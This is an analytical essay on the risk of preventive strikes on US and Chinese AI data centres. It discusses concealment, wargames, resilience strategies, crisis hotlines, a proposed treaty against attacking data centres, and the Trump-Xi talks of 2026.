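China's warhead build-up is well documented, but it began years before the current argument about bombing AI data centres. In response to the build-up, a bipartisan commission created by Congress recommended in October 2023 that the United States prepare to deploy more warheads, because it might have to deter China and Russia at the same time. Hu's call for a faster Chinese build-up gives supporters of that recommendation another argument, but there is no sign that his post has affected either government's plans.

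### The trouble with hidden data centres

A rival cannot bomb a hidden data centre it has not found. It also has less reason to bomb the data centres it has found if the hidden one could continue their work. But the rival then has to guess how much it has not found.

Suppose American satellites have found 20 large AI sites in China, and China then hides five more. If Washington learns that China is hiding sites but not how many, cautious officials may assume there are 15 hidden sites. Hiding the five data centres has made them safer, but it has also led the Americans to plan against 75 per cent more sites than they can see. Officials who already fear a surprise breakthrough will be the most alarmed, because they would expect it to happen at a hidden site.

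China would find it hard to correct the exaggeration. To prove that it had only five hidden sites, it would have to let inspectors search military bases, tunnels and factories that had nothing to do with AI. It would also have to reveal where the five were and what they were computing to prove that they were harmless, and this would help an American planner choose targets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the information that reassures one side can also expose the other to attack.

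Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are closely mixed and often look identical. Inspectors would have to examine trade secrets as well as military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by using different hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. But these labels would do little about a civilian model that became powerful enough to alarm a rival before any army had used it.

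Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but countries that fear an attack on their data centres will probably be less open.

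Moving a data centre underground can also give an attacker a reason to strike early. The work takes years and satellites can see the digging, so the attacker may expect to lose its chance once the site is finished. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its buried enrichment plant at Fordow would be out of reach of Israeli bombs. Israel did not attack then, but the argument put pressure on its government and on Washington to act before the plant was out of reach.

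Some precautions avoid most of these difficulties. Spare transformers, backup cooling and copies of model weights stored at several ordinary sites would help a country recover from a raid without making its total computing power harder to estimate.

### RAND's exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players take the parts of the senior officials who advise the president on national security, to explore how they might respond to sudden AI news. RAND describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Rich Girven, a researcher involved, says the aim is to bring "structured feedback" to a subject that is still largely speculative. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, the last of which is closest to the situation that worries Stokes.

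*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. A facilitator acting as national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players advise the president on how to respond.

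The players first had to decide whether to believe the claims. They argued about whether China could meet its deadline, whether the company really had AGI, and what was holding AI developers back. Many recommended more investment, looser energy regulation, or giving companies access to government data, some of it classified. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead.

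Their views on that last question shaped how much risk they would accept. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favour speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

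This fits the earlier calculation of critical risk, in which the attacker's fear of waiting mattered as much as the defender's threat. It also suggests that officials who have read the same intelligence could differ widely in how much they fear waiting, so a Chinese threat that deterred one group of presidential advisers might fail against another.

The exercise covers only the American half of a spiral, because all the players represented the US government and no Chinese team responded to their decision. CSIS did include an opponent in the exercise it ran on 21 July 2026, in which members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during an imagined Taiwan crisis in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing.

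In the game, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport sites, it added attacks on logistics software and the companies that ran it. In the third move, it corrupted the data that AI systems used to plan shipments. If data centres were hardened, an attacker could similarly turn to the power supply, contractors or software instead. But the token rules determined who controlled each target, so the game offers little evidence about whether either government would escalate to missiles.

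Small exercises are useful for revealing options that planners have missed, information they lack and arguments that persuade a group of experts, but they are poor at estimating probabilities. If all six groups in an exercise had rejected a strike on China, up to 39 per cent of similar groups might still choose one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because at that rate six groups in a row would refuse about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

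Adding more players to each exercise does not help much, because players influence one another. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on 119 officials, analysts and experts for a scenario about an AI-generated virus, but ran only ten exercises. None of the participants faced the consequences of their decisions, and a real president might be bolder or more cautious than any of them.

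### Restraint and resilience

Richardson's equations give a rough way to compare remedies. With reactivity of 0.9, either halving both sides' grievance or lowering reactivity to 0.8 cuts the final level of arms from 10 to 5. With reactivity of 0.5, halving grievance cuts the level from 2 to 1, but lowering reactivity to 0.4 cuts it only to about 1.7. When both sides already react strongly to each other, calming their reactions may therefore be more useful than settling their underlying quarrel, and the quarrel is probably harder to settle.

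Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that Washington make this its official doctrine. He also wants Washington to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not expect the United States to subjugate them. These measures would reduce grievance. He accepts that promises alone would not overcome distrust, but thinks they would provide a basis for further steps.

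Mazarr believes restraint is feasible because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. An advance in software might come long before one in biology or manufacturing, so neither country would suddenly be helpless. If he is wrong, the American promise of restraint is most likely to fail when China most needs it, because a president who expected to lose everything within months would have little reason to keep it.

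Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience, which he calls the counterpart of guaranteed retaliation in the Cold War. A country would disperse, harden and defend its data centres, and prepare its society to keep functioning after an attack. A government that expects its AI industry to survive has less need to respond to every hostile plan. Mazarr also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate by a wide range of means, so his proposal is only a partial alternative to threats like Hu's. The main difference is that he would combine the threat with a clear promise of restraint.

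Two parts of Mazarr's strategy conflict if both countries adopt them. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI and to hide parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each government would obstruct the other's intelligence gathering. Dispersal, spare equipment and faster repairs fit his aim of reassurance better than concealment does.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar for a world in which governments expect the first country with AGI to keep an overwhelming advantage. Its goal is for the United States to be able to survive the transition whoever leads it, not to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller would make the AI industry more resilient, and they would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

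In the earlier illustration, delaying a rival by six months was worth at most 0.45 to the attacker, less than the 0.5 it lost from the strike itself. Better backups that cut the delay from two years to six months would therefore make the strike a net loss even if nobody retaliated. China could get this benefit without persuading Washington that it would fire a missile at the American homeland.

The other half of the Rideout strategy is more likely to feed a spiral. Beijing might see American weapons designed to counter Chinese AI as part of a plan to disarm it, especially as Chinese researchers already fear that AI will help the United States find their missiles. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would reassure Beijing most if Washington favoured countermeasures that protected American systems over those that attacked Chinese ones.

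### Warnings and hotlines

A hotline can give leaders time to discover a misunderstanding, but it cannot remove a reason for war. Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, writes in the Tsinghua collection that one of Khrushchev's most important letters to Kennedy during the Cuban crisis took almost 12 hours to decode. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963, and used it during the Middle East war of 1967 and in 1971 and 1973. Dong argues that the link gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, although it settled none of their underlying disputes.

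Qi wants a US-China line for AI incidents to have an even narrower purpose. The two sides would use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had disguised its origin. They would not try to assign blame during the incident. Each side would quickly send a short standard message giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, its initial confidence about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the incident.

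This could prevent a crisis after a fire or software failure at a Chinese data centre that Beijing suspected was sabotage. It would help little with a deliberate American raid, since a government that had planned one could lie about it. After a raid, though, Washington might use the line to say that no more bombers were coming, and Beijing might use it to say that a missile already in flight carried a conventional warhead. Both messages would be hard to believe, but without them officials would have to guess.

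A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In 1969 a Chinese operator refused to put the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, through to Mao. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often treated military contacts as a favour that it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when they are most useful.

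Routine notices are easier to keep going because they do not depend on a leader's mood. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, and China made a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009. A similar agreement between China and the United States would make it harder to mistake a Chinese test for an attack. It would probably not cover Hu's retaliatory missile, because governments at war seldom announce attacks in advance.

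### A promise not to attack data centres

An agreement between India and Pakistan is a more direct precedent. In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In 1985 the two countries' leaders agreed in principle not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and on 31 December 1988 their governments signed a treaty. Each country promises not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude.

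They continued to do so through the Kargil war of 1999 and the military crises of 2001–02 and 2019. When they fired missiles at each other's air bases in May 2025, neither is known to have bombed a listed nuclear facility. The treaty may not explain this restraint, because each country also had reason to fear radioactive fallout and nuclear retaliation. But the treaty shows that two hostile nuclear powers can keep a limited agreement while fighting about other things.

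The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's data centres above a certain electrical capacity, and list the sites covered. The largest sites are already visible from space, so listing them would give an attacker little new information. The promise would reduce one source of grievance, and a country that broke it would lose support among its allies. The promise would also give Beijing a clear way to describe a raid as illegal without threatening anyone in advance.

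Smaller and hidden sites would be much harder to include. China might leave them off the list to keep them safe, but Washington would then suspect China of using the treaty to protect ordinary data centres while it pursued AGI elsewhere. The treaty between India and Pakistan has no inspectors to check that the lists are complete. Its parties can tolerate some omissions because they only promise not to attack, whereas Americans who fear a Chinese breakthrough would want to know what was happening inside the protected buildings.

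The treaty would also have to define an attack. Satellites and journalists would soon expose a bombing raid, but sabotage would be harder to identify, because a transformer can also explode by accident and a training run can also fail because of bad code. A promise that covered only physical force would still allow the methods that Stokes thinks are less likely to start a war. Extending it to hacking would make it much harder to enforce, and a false accusation could itself start a crisis.

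Military commanders would also object, because they would want to be free to destroy a data centre that was helping to guide missiles during a war. The two governments could exclude military sites, but cloud companies serve armies and civilians from the same buildings, so each side could claim that almost any large centre was military, and few might remain protected. A peacetime promise not to carry out preventive strikes on data centres would be easier to define, and it would cover the attack that Stokes and Hu are arguing about.

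Inspectors could not confirm that Washington had stopped preparing such strikes, because a target list is a computer file that can be hidden, so China would still need backups and some ability to retaliate. Many Americans would also refuse to protect a Chinese project that they considered a threat to their country, and Chinese officials might feel the same about American projects. The proposal is most likely to succeed while neither government thinks the other is close to AGI, so there is a case for negotiating it early.

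### Trump and Xi's talks in 2026

The two governments have discussed AI regularly this year, but mostly in broad terms. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in Beijing in May follows earlier talks. The Biden administration held one round of talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Tsinghua collection records 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

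Xi visited Washington for three days in late September, about three weeks after Hu's post. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. This is close to what Qi had recommended. Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but had set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

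Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xinhua also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

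Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reports. That is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, had suggested extending the same principle to powerful conventional weapons, and on Bessent's account it would apply to Hu's missile. It would rule out fully automatic retaliation for a raid on a data centre, but it would still allow an American president to order the raid and a Chinese commander with the authority to fire at an American base to do so.

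The competition continued during the talks. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disagreements over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two sides also differed over whether the world needs common rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the understanding on human control would survive the competition, but he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

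Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's mentions a promise not to attack data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, but the action plan would be a natural place for a missile launch notification agreement, which would be much easier to negotiate than a treaty protecting data centres.
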